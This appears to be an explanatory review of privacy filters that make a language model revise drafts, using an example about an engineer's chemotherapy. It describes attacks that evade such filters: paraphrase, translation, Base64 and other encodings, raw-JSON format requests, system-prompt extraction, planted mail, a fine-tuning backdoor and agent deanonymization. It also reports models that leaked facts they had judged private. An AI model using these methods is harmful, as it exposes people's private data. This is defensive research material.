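# Privacy filters that ask a language model to revise its answer, and the attacks on them

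## How a filter-and-requery system works

A filter-and-requery system uses an output filter to check a language model's draft for private information before the recipient sees it. If the filter finds any, the system withholds the draft, asks a model to revise it, and checks the revision. This cycle is called the requery loop. Assistants that read a person's mail, calendar and notes and also send messages need a safeguard like this, because they routinely read information that their recipients are not allowed to know.

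For example, a project manager has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox. A client asks how the project is going, and the manager tells the assistant to reply with an update. Daniel, the engineer in charge of testing, has emailed her that he has started chemotherapy and will be away for six weeks, so testing will finish on 14 March instead of 31 January. The reply must give the client the new date without revealing that Daniel is ill.

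A model can easily get this wrong, because the private fact explains the fact that the client needs. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a set of 265 simulated workplace scenarios, measures how much personal information a model carries over when it gathers the facts for a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried over 0.2% of the personal facts irrelevant to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact that the task needed.

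### From draft to release

The filter should check text at the point where it leaves the system. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that does this for email. When the assistant calls the tool that sends mail, a wrapper around the tool captures the recipients, subject and body before delivery. The wrapper lets through only the exact text that passed the check. If the assistant then tries to send a different body, the inspection starts again, so the assistant cannot choose whether its message is inspected.

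In outline the system runs like this:

```
draft   = model(request, private_context)
retries = 0

loop:
    verdict, message = filter(draft, recipients, constraint)

    if verdict == PASS:
        send(draft)              # exactly the text that passed
        stop

    if retries == MAX_RETRIES:
        stop                     # fail closed: send nothing

    draft   = rewriter(draft, message, request)
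    retries = retries + 1
```

Suppose the first draft tells the client that testing will finish on 14 March because Daniel is having chemotherapy. The filter rejects it and returns a message, perhaps "This draft discloses a colleague's medical treatment." The rewriter produces a second draft with the same date but gives a staffing change as the reason. The filter passes this draft, and the client receives it. If every revision had failed until the retries ran out, the client would have received nothing.

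Designs implement each of these lines differently. The rewriter can be the model that wrote the draft, working in the same session, where it can still see the mailbox contents, its earlier drafts and the filter's comments. It can also be a separate, smaller model that edits the text without searching the mailbox again. Cai and colleagues built both versions and measured their leaks on email tasks. In both, the rewriter receives the filter's comments word for word. The separate rewriter gets at most three rounds, while the original model gets at most 25 turns for its whole session. Both versions fail closed.

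Rejection messages can contain much less or much more information than the one above. The simplest systems send no message and re-run the model until an output passes, a method researchers first studied for text memorised from training data. Guardrails AI, a software library for checking model outputs, sends the model an error message. In its documentation's example, the message repeats the rejected text and lists the offending words. A parameter sets the number of retries.

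### Blocking, redacting, requerying

The simplest alternative to requerying is blocking. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a commercial product for controlling agents, a blocking rule stops the request and returns a message the operator wrote beforehand. Blocking keeps Daniel's illness from the client, but the client also gets no date, and the manager has to write the email herself.

Redaction keeps the email but removes the sensitive parts. Guardrails AI can run a detector for personal data and replace names and email addresses with placeholders. In the first draft, this kind of detector would remove Daniel's name but leave the mention of chemotherapy, so a client who knows who runs the testing could still tell who is being treated. If the detector also masked "chemotherapy", the email would still show that someone is away for six weeks for a reason the company has hidden, and the client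 might try to guess the reason.

Requerying is attractive because a rewriter can repair the sentence around a deleted detail. It can drop the reason, keep the date and leave an email that reads normally. If deleting a sensitive detail would make the email useless, the rewriter in Cai and colleagues' design should replace it with a safer, more general statement that serves the same purpose. Each rejection requires at least one more call to a model, and usually a second run of the filter. Operators can also combine the methods. One setting in Guardrails AI applies a fixed correction, checks the result, and goes back to the model only if the corrected text still fails.

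### Stating what may go to whom

A filter needs a privacy constraint to apply, and "never mention illness" would be a bad one because the manager already knows about Daniel's treatment and the personnel department may need to know. Most research on these systems takes its constraints from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, work or family life.

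An information flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. In her example from *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), a credit bureau sends the contents of a mortgage applicant's credit report to a bank on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Because none of these elements can stand in for the others, she rejects definitions of privacy as a list of sensitive data or as control over one's own data.

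In the email to the client, the manager is the sender (through her assistant), the client is the recipient, Daniel is the subject and the type of information is health information. Daniel told the manager in confidence so that she could plan around his absence. The same sentence would be acceptable if the recipient were the personnel department, or if Daniel had agreed to let the client know. The filter therefore has to check every recipient, including anyone copied, as well as the text.

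For testing, researchers simplify the norm so that they can count violations. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) defines an allow-set *A(f)* for each sensitive fact *f*, containing the people who may know it, and counts a violation when *f* reaches a recipient outside *A(f)*. For Daniel's illness, the set might contain Daniel, the manager and the personnel department.

Nobody writes such a set for every fact in a real mailbox, so the filter has to infer the norm from the surrounding messages. People do not fully agree on the norm. When Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to label facts from their information-technology scenarios, the specialists matched the benchmark's answer on whether a fact belonged in the task in 86.5% of cases, and on who was entitled to know it in 80.6%. Some of what a study counts as a leak or a false alarm is probably disagreement of this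 kind. One assistant may act in several social settings at once, and according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), it remains contested whether the theory of contextual integrity needs revising, supplementing or replacing for such systems. Contextual integrity is still the standard vocabulary for the filters in use.

### Verbatim, paraphrased and inferential leakage

A draft can disclose Daniel's illness in three ways. Verbatim leakage repeats the source's words, such as "Daniel has started chemotherapy." Paraphrased leakage states the same fact in other words, such as "Daniel is undergoing treatment for cancer." Inferential leakage gives clues from which the reader can work out the fact. For example, an email might say that Daniel is away until mid-March and will answer questions between appointments when he has the strength. Most clients would infer that he is ill, even though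 the email names no illness.

A string match on "chemotherapy" catches only text that contains the word, while a filter that compares meanings can also catch a paraphrase. Inferential leakage is harder to catch because it depends on what the recipient already knows, and the filter may have no record of that. Staab and colleagues report a case in which an assistant sent a manager an agenda that mentioned deviations from a procedure and remedial actions. The manager was the subject of a confidential audit, and the agenda revealed it. The researchers regard such leaks as particularly hard for a filter that runs after the message is written, since the message may contain no sensitive item.

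Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, offer a way to make inferential leakage measurable. Their example is an assistant that mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions, from which a reader can tell that the patient has depression. For an attacker trying to learn a protected value, they define success as a rise in belief:

Pr(value | conversation so far) − Pr(value | before the conversation) ≥ α

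where α is a threshold that the tester chooses. The subtraction matters. A client who had already heard about Daniel's illness would learn little from a careless email, while one who had no idea would learn a great deal from the same words. In their experiments a model guesses the protected value several times from altered versions of the conversation, and the test records an inferential leak when one guess recurs often enough and is correct.

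Leak rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different counting rules. Cai and colleagues count exact disclosure, close paraphrase and strong implication as leaks. Counting only exact repeats of the original words would give a lower rate for the same emails.

### PrivacyChecker

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrivacyChecker, a filter based on contextual integrity. The work started from the finding that GPT-4o, when given a general instruction to respect privacy, recognised private information as private in 98% of test questions but still leaked it in 33.1% of the cases where it had to act. In the leaking cases, the model's written reasoning was almost entirely about finishing the task.

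PrivacyChecker makes the privacy question a compulsory step. Its prompt requires the model to list every flow of information that the task involves, one type of information at a time, and fill in the five elements of contextual integrity for each. The model then marks a flow yes if the detail is necessary and this recipient may have it, and no otherwise. The final text must replace any detail marked no with a high-level summary, without quoting or paraphrasing it. For the client's email, the list would include at least the new test date (yes) and Daniel's treatment (no).

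Whether the summary rule protects a secret depends on the exact constraint. "For medical reasons" is a high-level summary of chemotherapy, but it still reveals to the client that Daniel is ill. In their own system, Staab and colleagues prefer to omit information when a general category would itself reveal the secret.

The main test used 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out a task such as answering an email. The leak rate is the share of cases in which the assistant's final action discloses a sensitive item. The baseline is the same model with the general privacy instruction.

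| Model | Baseline leak rate | With PrivacyChecker | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.08% | 7.30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 33.06% | 8.32% | 75% |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.41% | 9.55% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 36.11% | 11.76% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 37.52% | 15.91% | 58% |
| o1 | 27.24% | 11.63% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 43.17% | 22.39% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-reasoning | 39.76% | 24.20% | 39% |

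Wang and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of over 75% across models, which overstates the results. DeepSeek-R1's reduction exceeds 75%, GPT-4o's falls just short, and the smallest model's is less than 50%. The figures also come from a single prompt that makes the model examine the flows before it writes. No draft goes back for revision, so the figures measure the quality of the model's judgment, not the effect of a requery loop.

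Live tests of PrivacyChecker had OpenAI's o3 use real Gmail and Notion tools on 150 tasks. They compared three placements: in the assistant's general instructions, in the description of the mail tool, and as a separate tool that the assistant must call before sending. The separate tool is a filter-and-requery system. It reads the draft and returns its analysis, and the assistant must revise and resubmit until the tool reports no leak. The instructions set no maximum number of rounds. The separate tool reduced the leak rate from 26.3% to 5.3%, compared with 8.0% and 8.7% for the other two placements. When the request came from a second assistant instead of directly from the user, the separate tool did worse than the others, reducing the rate from 24.3% to 8.7%, while the other two each reduced it to 6.7%. On 150 tasks, the difference between 5.3% and 8.7% is about five emails. The tests show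 that each placement helps, but they are too small to show that the loop works better than a prompt. On 36 harder cases with three tools, the version in the general instructions still leaked 16.7% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28.6%.

The researchers also read all 36 leaks that remained for DeepSeek-R1 in the main test. In 18, the model had found the sensitive flow and wrongly allowed it. In three it had overlooked the flow, and four were problems with the automatic scoring. In the other 11, it had correctly refused the flow but disclosed the information anyway. These 11 matter most for a requery loop, which relies on a model to act on a correct objection. GPT-4o also leaked in 4.26% of cases when the researchers gave it the sensitive flow from the benchmark's own annotations and explicitly told it not to share it.

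Gupta and colleagues later tested PrivacyChecker on GPT-5.6 Sol. It reduced the share of inappropriate facts that got through from 24.8% to 6%, but it also reduced the share of necessary facts kept from 97.0% to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues had found only a small loss of helpfulness (from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3 for GPT-4o), but a dropped date can lower a count of the facts kept without changing a general helpfulness score. Neither study tested the filter against anyone trying to defeat it.

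### Who may be attacking

Leaks often happen without an attacker. A manager's request and a client's question can both be honest, and the assistant's first draft can still reveal private information. Staab and colleagues ran six models without any privacy defence through 986 sequences of about six office tasks each. Depending on the model, 68.1% to 89.5% of single steps were free of a detected violation, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences were. Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks occurred on steps where the assistant did what the user wanted, so the user had no failed task to alert them.

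These rates probably overstate the danger in an ordinary mailbox, because the researchers deliberately placed protected facts next to the facts the tasks required. The rates in *AgentCIScope* (2026) probably overstate it too, because the study kept only test cases that had already made one agent leak. Its comparison between types of information is more useful. The 12 agents it tested protected explicit identifiers and passwords far better than contextual and behavioural information, which includes facts like Daniel's absence.

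Telling the model to be careful has had mixed results. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a restrictive instruction cut leakage from 51.7% to 19.0%, averaged over three models that operate a computer. Staab and colleagues tried a general privacy instruction on three models. It changed the share of clean steps by at most 3.2 percentage points and lowered it for one model. The two studies used different wording and tasks, and even the better result leaves many leaks for a filter to catch.

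The first real attacker is the requester, here the client, who wants to know why testing is late and can choose how to ask. Cai and colleagues use the term "strategic request" for one that looks like a legitimate task but is worded to obtain exact values, original records or supporting evidence. The requester controls the question and sees the released reply. In Das and colleagues' set-up, the attacker also knows the general situation but does not see the private records or the assistant's confidential instructions. A requester who can write again becomes an adaptive attacker and can base each question on the last answer. Rejected drafts and rejection messages normally stay inside the system, although the requester may be able to infer from a refusal or a long delay that something failed the check.

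A third party can attack without asking for anything, by planting text that the model will read. The mailbox accepts mail from strangers, and a message can contain instructions addressed to the assistant. This attacker controls part of the model's input but sees the output only if they are already on the thread or can get the assistant to add a recipient. The separate-tool version of PrivacyChecker reads a log of the assistant's actions along with the email, so a sentence hidden in a message could reach the filter as well as the assistant. Wang and colleagues list poisoned memory among the things that could disrupt their filter's judgment, but they did not test it. The client in the example can both ask for information and plant text, since the question about the project is itself an email that the assistant reads.

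## Rewording, translation and reformatting that pass the filter

Suppose the filter on the manager's outgoing mail rejects any draft that contains "Daniel", "chemotherapy" or "cancer". This is a string match, which compares the characters in the draft with those on a list. Engineers can make it ignore capital letters or accept several spellings, but it still compares only characters. The client would learn about the illness from "Our test lead is having treatment at the oncology clinic" or from a French sentence about *chimiothérapie*, but the filter would pass both because neither contains a listed word.

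### Near copies of memorised text

Language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training data, including personal details. To prevent this, a filter can compare the output with the training data and withhold anything that matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter to find out what it would miss, in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*.

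"Retroactive censoring" means re-running the model until a finished output no longer matches the training data. If the model assigns a high enough probability to a memorised passage, every new run may produce it again, and the user gets no answer. The method also misses an output that begins as a copy and then departs from the original, because the output as a whole doesn't match.

Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks the text while the model is writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. MemFree sets a token's probability to zero if adding it would complete a sequence of *n* tokens that occurs in the training data:

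Pr(t | text so far) = 0 if the last n − 1 tokens followed by t occur in the training data

The model then chooses among the remaining tokens, so the system never has to discard a whole output. The researchers used n = 10. A smaller n would block common phrases more often, and a larger one would let longer copied passages through.

The check has to be fast, and the training data in their experiments, a public collection called the Pile, comes to about 800 gigabytes. They therefore stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence someone has entered but occasionally reports one that nobody entered. For N sequences and a false positive rate f, the table needs

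m = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

bits. At their rate of 1%, that is fewer than ten bits per sequence, whatever its length. Because models mostly memorise text that recurs, the researchers entered only sequences that occur at least ten times, and the table took up 1.6 gigabytes. Storing every 10-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

In the test, models from the GPT-Neo family received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile and generated the next 50. The largest model, with six billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With MemFree it reproduced four, all too rare to be in the table.

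Many of the other outputs stayed close to the originals. The researchers measured closeness with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared short word sequences, and treated anything above 0.75 as memorised. With MemFree the score stayed near 0.6 at every model size, below the cut-off, so the filter did change a good deal of text. But a human reader would consider some outputs nearly identical to the originals, with a misspelling, an extra space, or "&" in place of "and".

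The models evaded the filter without being asked to. When MemFree blocks the tenth token of a memorised passage, the model takes its next most likely token, which can be a trivial variant. That token breaks the match for the next nine, so the model can continue the passage. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. A requery loop that relies on a string match has the same weakness, because it releases the first draft that passes and changing one word can be enough to pass.

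GitHub's Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool, had an optional filter of this type that suppressed suggestions matching public code over a stretch of about 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When they typed the opening lines as published, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they wrote the lines as comments or gave the variables French names, it produced the rest. The commented version was the original code, word for word, with a comment mark in front of each line. Even without such changes, Copilot sometimes continued text that was common in public sources with copies that passed the filter because they differed in capitals, spacing or small errors. GitHub had not published the filter's exact method, so the researchers could only test it from outside.

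Exact matching also produces false alarms. Ippolito and colleagues looked up the reference answers to standard benchmark tasks in their table. In a set of summaries of American bills, only 3.0% of the 10-token sequences were in the table, but 88.6% of the summaries contained at least one match. Some of these matches are titles of laws, and others are due to chance. With a false positive rate of 1% per lookup, a text with 100 lookups has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one false match. MemFree changes a single token after a match, but a filter that rejected the whole draft would send most of these harmless summaries back for revision. Its rejections would also help an attacker test whether a particular text is in the protected set.

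Later work has strengthened the guarantee for exact copies but has not extended it to text that conveys the same meaning in different words. BloomScrub, presented in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), also uses a Bloom filter and finds every verbatim quotation of at least 25 characters. Copyright disputes tend to concern long passages, but a private fact can be shorter than this minimum, such as "Daniel's chemotherapy", which has 21 characters.

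### Paraphrased documents

A manager's mailbox is more like the documents used in retrieval-augmented generation than like a model's training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, measured how well an output filter protects those documents against both copying and paraphrase.

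The attack assumes that the attacker has planted examples that make up 5% of the model's fine-tuning data. These examples teach the model to output the fetched documents, either copied or reworded, whenever a trigger word appears in the question. Few requesters could arrange this. Three earlier attacks that needed no planted examples succeeded on 1% of questions or fewer against Gemma-2B-IT, the model used in the filter test. The rates below are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary requesters would succeed, but comparing the two columns is still informative. Each figure is the share of medical exam questions for which the attack extracted at least one of the three fetched documents.

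| Defence | Copied documents | Paraphrased documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the documents | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The filter compared named entities, such as drugs, diseases and organisations, and blocked an answer if more than 95% of them overlapped with the source. Peng and colleagues used the same 95% threshold to define a copy, so the filter was bound to reduce copying to zero. They counted a paraphrase as successful if the overlap was at least 61%. The 43.0% that remained were therefore most likely paraphrases with an overlap between 61% and 95%.

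By the same arithmetic, lowering the filter's threshold to 61% would also reduce this figure to zero. But it would block many good answers, because a correct answer about a drug has to name the drug and usually the disease. The client's email has the same problem, since the permitted update and the forbidden explanation both mention the project, the tests and the date.

### Changing the format or the language

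A requester can also ask for the answer in a different format. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes an authorised attack (a red-team exercise) by the security company Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant. The assistant's safeguard was in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The assistant refused the first 129 attempts, all of which asked it in some way to talk about itself.

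The testers then stopped asking for internal information and asked for ordinary answers as raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The second such request worked. They went on to obtain the assistant's calls to its tools, the documents it had retrieved, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. They never obtained the system prompt.

For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer, running on GPT-4.1-mini. The demonstration shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. The assistant passes the model's output to the user unchecked, so the demonstration is evidence against relying on instructions to the model. El Yadini recommends adding an output filter.

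In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) measured how often requests for reformatted secrets succeed. They wrote system prompts containing secrets such as access keys, kept 46 whose contents the models refused to reveal when asked directly, and then asked seven models for the same contents in various formats. Another model judged the replies and counted any partial, paraphrased or encoded disclosure as a leak.

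| Requested format | Leak rate, GPT-4.1-mini | Range across seven models | Would a string match still find an access key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAML, a format for settings files | 95.7% | 50–96% | Yes |
| Letters replaced by similar-looking digits | 34.8% | 13–72% | No |
| Base64, an encoding for files | 8.7% | 4–26% | No |
| Morse code | 6.5% | 0–20% | No |

The last column is inferred from the formats, because the researchers tested the models' refusals and did not add an external filter. YAML worked best against most of the models, but it leaves the key's characters intact, so a simple output filter would have caught the key. The other three formats would have hidden it, and replacing letters with digits still worked on most system prompts for some models. Making the confidentiality rule more explicit helped some models more than others. The YAML leak rate fell from 60.9% to 4.3% for Gemini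 2.5 Flash, but only from 95.7% to 63.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. All seven models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

Translation also gets models to reveal what their instructions forbid. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had an AI agent, steered by a researcher, try to obtain a random 16-character string from the system prompts of 363 models. It succeeded with 296 of them and with four newer ones. Of these 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. The high count for French may not mean that it is especially effective, because the agent began with a translation attack and dropped each model after its first success. It therefore tried later approaches only on models that had resisted the earlier ones.

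Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't use an output filter either. They counted a success only when the exact string appeared in a reply, so a filter that matched that string would have blocked all 300. Translating a reply leaves a random string unchanged but changes the word for Daniel's treatment.

### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

The best result for exact matching comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code) into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and protected them with different defences.

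A second instance of the same model acted as an adaptive attacker. It sent ten attacks per round and based each new round on rewritten versions of the highest-scoring attacks, patterns in the replies, and strategies it had seldom tried. Every defence that relied on instructions to the protected model failed between rounds 49 and 277. Screening the incoming requests failed at round 39.

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing strings from the system prompt. It went through six runs, each with 500 rounds (5,000 attacks), three on its own and three with all the other defences. No run produced a leak. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

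Deep and colleagues counted a secret as leaked only if its full value appeared in the reply, ignoring capitalization. They also gave smaller scores for the assistant's persona name and for seven or more consecutive words of the system prompt. A secret in Base64, a secret spelled out with a mark between the characters, a paraphrase and a fragment of a secret all scored zero. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss rewording and encoding. Because the two check for almost the same strings, a reply that passed the filter could almost never count as a leak.

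The rule also limited the attacker, which used the same score to select its attacks. An attack that drew out an encoded secret would have scored zero, so the attacker would have had no reason to develop it further. The study therefore shows that the filter reliably blocked the strings it checked for under long and varied attack, but not that the secrets were impossible to recover.

The researchers also tested the combined defences without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Leaking a single full secret scored 0.30, so none of these attacks did so. At least by this count, the remaining defences also protected the secrets themselves.

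*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference in which teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Each defence could combine instructions, a code filter and a language-model filter. Attackers won by submitting the correct secret, so a leak counted even if the model had disclosed it in a disguised form.

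Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once, though only 4% of the 137,063 conversations led to a correct answer. One of the three winning defences removed the secret even when the model wrote it in Base64 or two other standard encodings. The winning attackers got around filters by having the model describe the secret's characters one at a time, or write the secret in a code invented during the conversation, which the operator could not have listed in advance.

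These results are compatible because a token, unlike a medical fact, is useful to a thief only as an exact sequence of characters, so a paraphrase is no use. A thief could recover a token from a reversible encoding, but an operator can decode the common encodings before matching. An assistant that leaks a token by accident will usually copy it exactly, and a string match will catch it. Exact matching is therefore a strong defence against accidental leaks of account numbers, passwords and access keys, and a useful one against attackers.

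Any number of sentences can reveal Daniel's illness, and each does the same harm. An operator can add "oncology", "tumour" and the French terms to the list of blocked words, but the list will never cover every way of saying that he is seriously ill. Each added word also increases the false alarms. If the client's company makes hospital software, a filter that blocks "oncology" will reject ordinary project updates.

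### A language model as the filter

A filter can compare meanings instead of characters, usually by having a language model read the draft together with the privacy constraint. The model can recognise *chimiothérapie* as the treatment that the constraint forbids the assistant to mention, and it can also take the recipient into account.

Such a filter can identify sensitive information and still wrongly allow it, as happened in half of the leaks that Wang and colleagues examined after applying PrivacyChecker. Disguising the information can also make it harder to detect. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model that screens outputs for unsafe content missed fewer than 30% of stolen passages in recognisable form, but 94% of those disguised as system identifiers. A person might also overlook such a string, but a string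 match would find it if the disguised form were on its list.

An attacker can also try to persuade a filter that uses a language model, which is impossible with a string match. The attacker's text can reach the filter through the draft, which may repeat what the requester wrote. Deep and colleagues suggest supplementing their string match with a filter that judges meaning, but warn that it must run where the user can't influence it. Otherwise, the pressure that broke the model's own defences would also work on the filter.

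The competition teams had already seen some of these problems. One winning team used its language-model filter only to restore capital letters, because the filter made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions. Another did not rely on its filter because adaptive attackers could get past it. The teams used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Current models follow complicated instructions far better, so the unwanted edits are now weaker evidence against these filters than the successful attacks are.

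A cautious model can avoid many misses by rejecting more drafts, but false alarms have a cost as well. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, a study from the security company Lakera, express the trade-off as

V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the operator gives to usefulness. Security can be the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness the share of harmless sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A defence that blocks everything has perfect security and no usefulness. The organisers of the competition guarded against this by testing every defence on harmless requests, and they accepted 44 of the 72 submissions.

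Small error rates add up over a whole session. If a filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless emails, and these errors are independent, a manager who sends 20 emails has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In a requery loop, a false alarm usually leads to a rewrite instead of a refusal. This is less disruptive, but the rewriter may remove something the client needed.

Operators can use both methods and reject a draft if either one flags it. A leak then has to get past both, but their false alarms add up. Pfister and colleagues recommend choosing the rule for combining filters by measuring its effect on attackers and ordinary users together. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise operators to use fixed checks outside the model and never to let a language model alone make a consequential decision. That advice is easy to follow for an access key, which a string match can recognise by itself. But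 a string match has only a few obvious words to look for in the case of Daniel's illness, so the language model will decide most cases alone.

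## What can still be inferred after a rewrite

A rewrite that no longer mentions Daniel's chemotherapy may pass the filter, but whether it protects him depends on what the client believes after reading it.

### How a clue changes a reader's belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the rise in belief that makes a text an inferential leak:

odds after reading = odds before reading × Pr(text | ill) / Pr(text | not ill)

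The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the text if Daniel is seriously ill divided by its probability if he is not. Suppose the client knows that Daniel runs the testing and, before the email arrives, thinks there is a 2% chance that he is seriously ill. This is the prior, equal to odds of 1 to 49. The table uses invented probabilities to show the posterior, which is the client's belief after reading the reply, for three possible replies.

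| What the reply says | Probability if ill | Probability if not ill | Likelihood ratio | Client's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing will finish on 14 March | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 6% |
| The same, because Daniel is away for six weeks | 0.6 | 0.04 | 15 | 23% |
| The same, and he will answer questions between appointments when he has the strength | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 80% |

None of these replies names an illness. By Das and colleagues' measure, both replies that mention Daniel's absence leak at a threshold of 20 percentage points, but only the reply about appointments leaks at a threshold of 50.

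What a reader can infer depends as much on what they already believed as on the text. If the client had already heard that Daniel was in hospital in December, and put the chance of serious illness at 20%, the plain statement that he is away for six weeks would raise that estimate to 79%.

A good rewrite produces a text that the client would be about as likely to receive whether Daniel is ill or healthy. Deleting a word helps only if it brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Some increase in the client's suspicion may be unavoidable, because the client needs the new date and the delay is weak evidence that something has happened.

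### What models infer from ordinary text

People have always drawn conclusions like these, but language models make it practical to do so on a large scale. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. In the paper's opening example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

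The researchers then used a commercial Microsoft tool to mask the locations, names, organisations, dates and numbers in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. For the attributes people could most easily infer from the text, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For moderately difficult attributes, which took more reasoning, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. The tool could remove a city's name but left the local habits and phrases that pointed to the city.

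GPT-4 is more than three years old. Within a family of models, larger ones generally infer attributes more accurately, according to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), although size is a poor guide across families. More importantly, models can now search the web for background information missing from the text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed direct identifiers from summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then asked an AI agent to identify the users. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

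These users had linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. In a harder test on redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, as far as Lermen and colleagues could verify by hand. A client who wants to know why Daniel is away could use the same kind of agent to combine a clue in an email with public information about him.

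*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the email example. It gave assistants a memory containing everyday facts about a user and three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, meals, transport and meetings. A separate model read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender.

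The researchers used only combinations in which the assistant could complete the task without the sensitive records. They also ran every task with those records removed and subtracted the rate at which the guesser still named the attribute. Like the prior in the calculation above, this control separates real clues from lucky guesses and stereotypes. The figures below are for assistants instructed not to overshare. A case counts as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away.

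| Model | Attribute named in the reply | Inferred at first guess | Inferred within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Many of the clues came from helpful additions that nobody had asked for, such as a request for a fridge for medication, a meal without added salt, or a return before sundown on Friday. More reasoning did little to remove these clues. Without the privacy instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut explicit naming from 18.1% to 4.9%, but reduced first-guess inference only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

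The gap between naming and inferring looks larger here than it would in other studies, for two reasons. First, a reply counted as naming the attribute only if it contained a word from a short list, so a mention of carrying insulin counted as inference. Cai and colleagues would probably have counted it as strong implication. Second, the guesser had instructions to look for private attributes, which an ordinary hotel clerk would not do. Even so, the results show that a filter that looks for the condition's name would pass many replies that reveal the condition.

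### How often a rewrite blocks the inference

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and software could rewrite a text to prevent an inference. They chose 32 short synthetic comments, each revealing one attribute of its writer. They told 240 American participants which attribute it was and asked them to hide it while keeping the meaning. They gave ChatGPT the same task with a simple prompt, and also ran Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information and replaces it with a placeholder or something more general. A rewrite succeeded if a language model could no longer infer the attribute.

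| Rewriter | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, replacement | 24% |
| Rescriber, abstraction | 12% |

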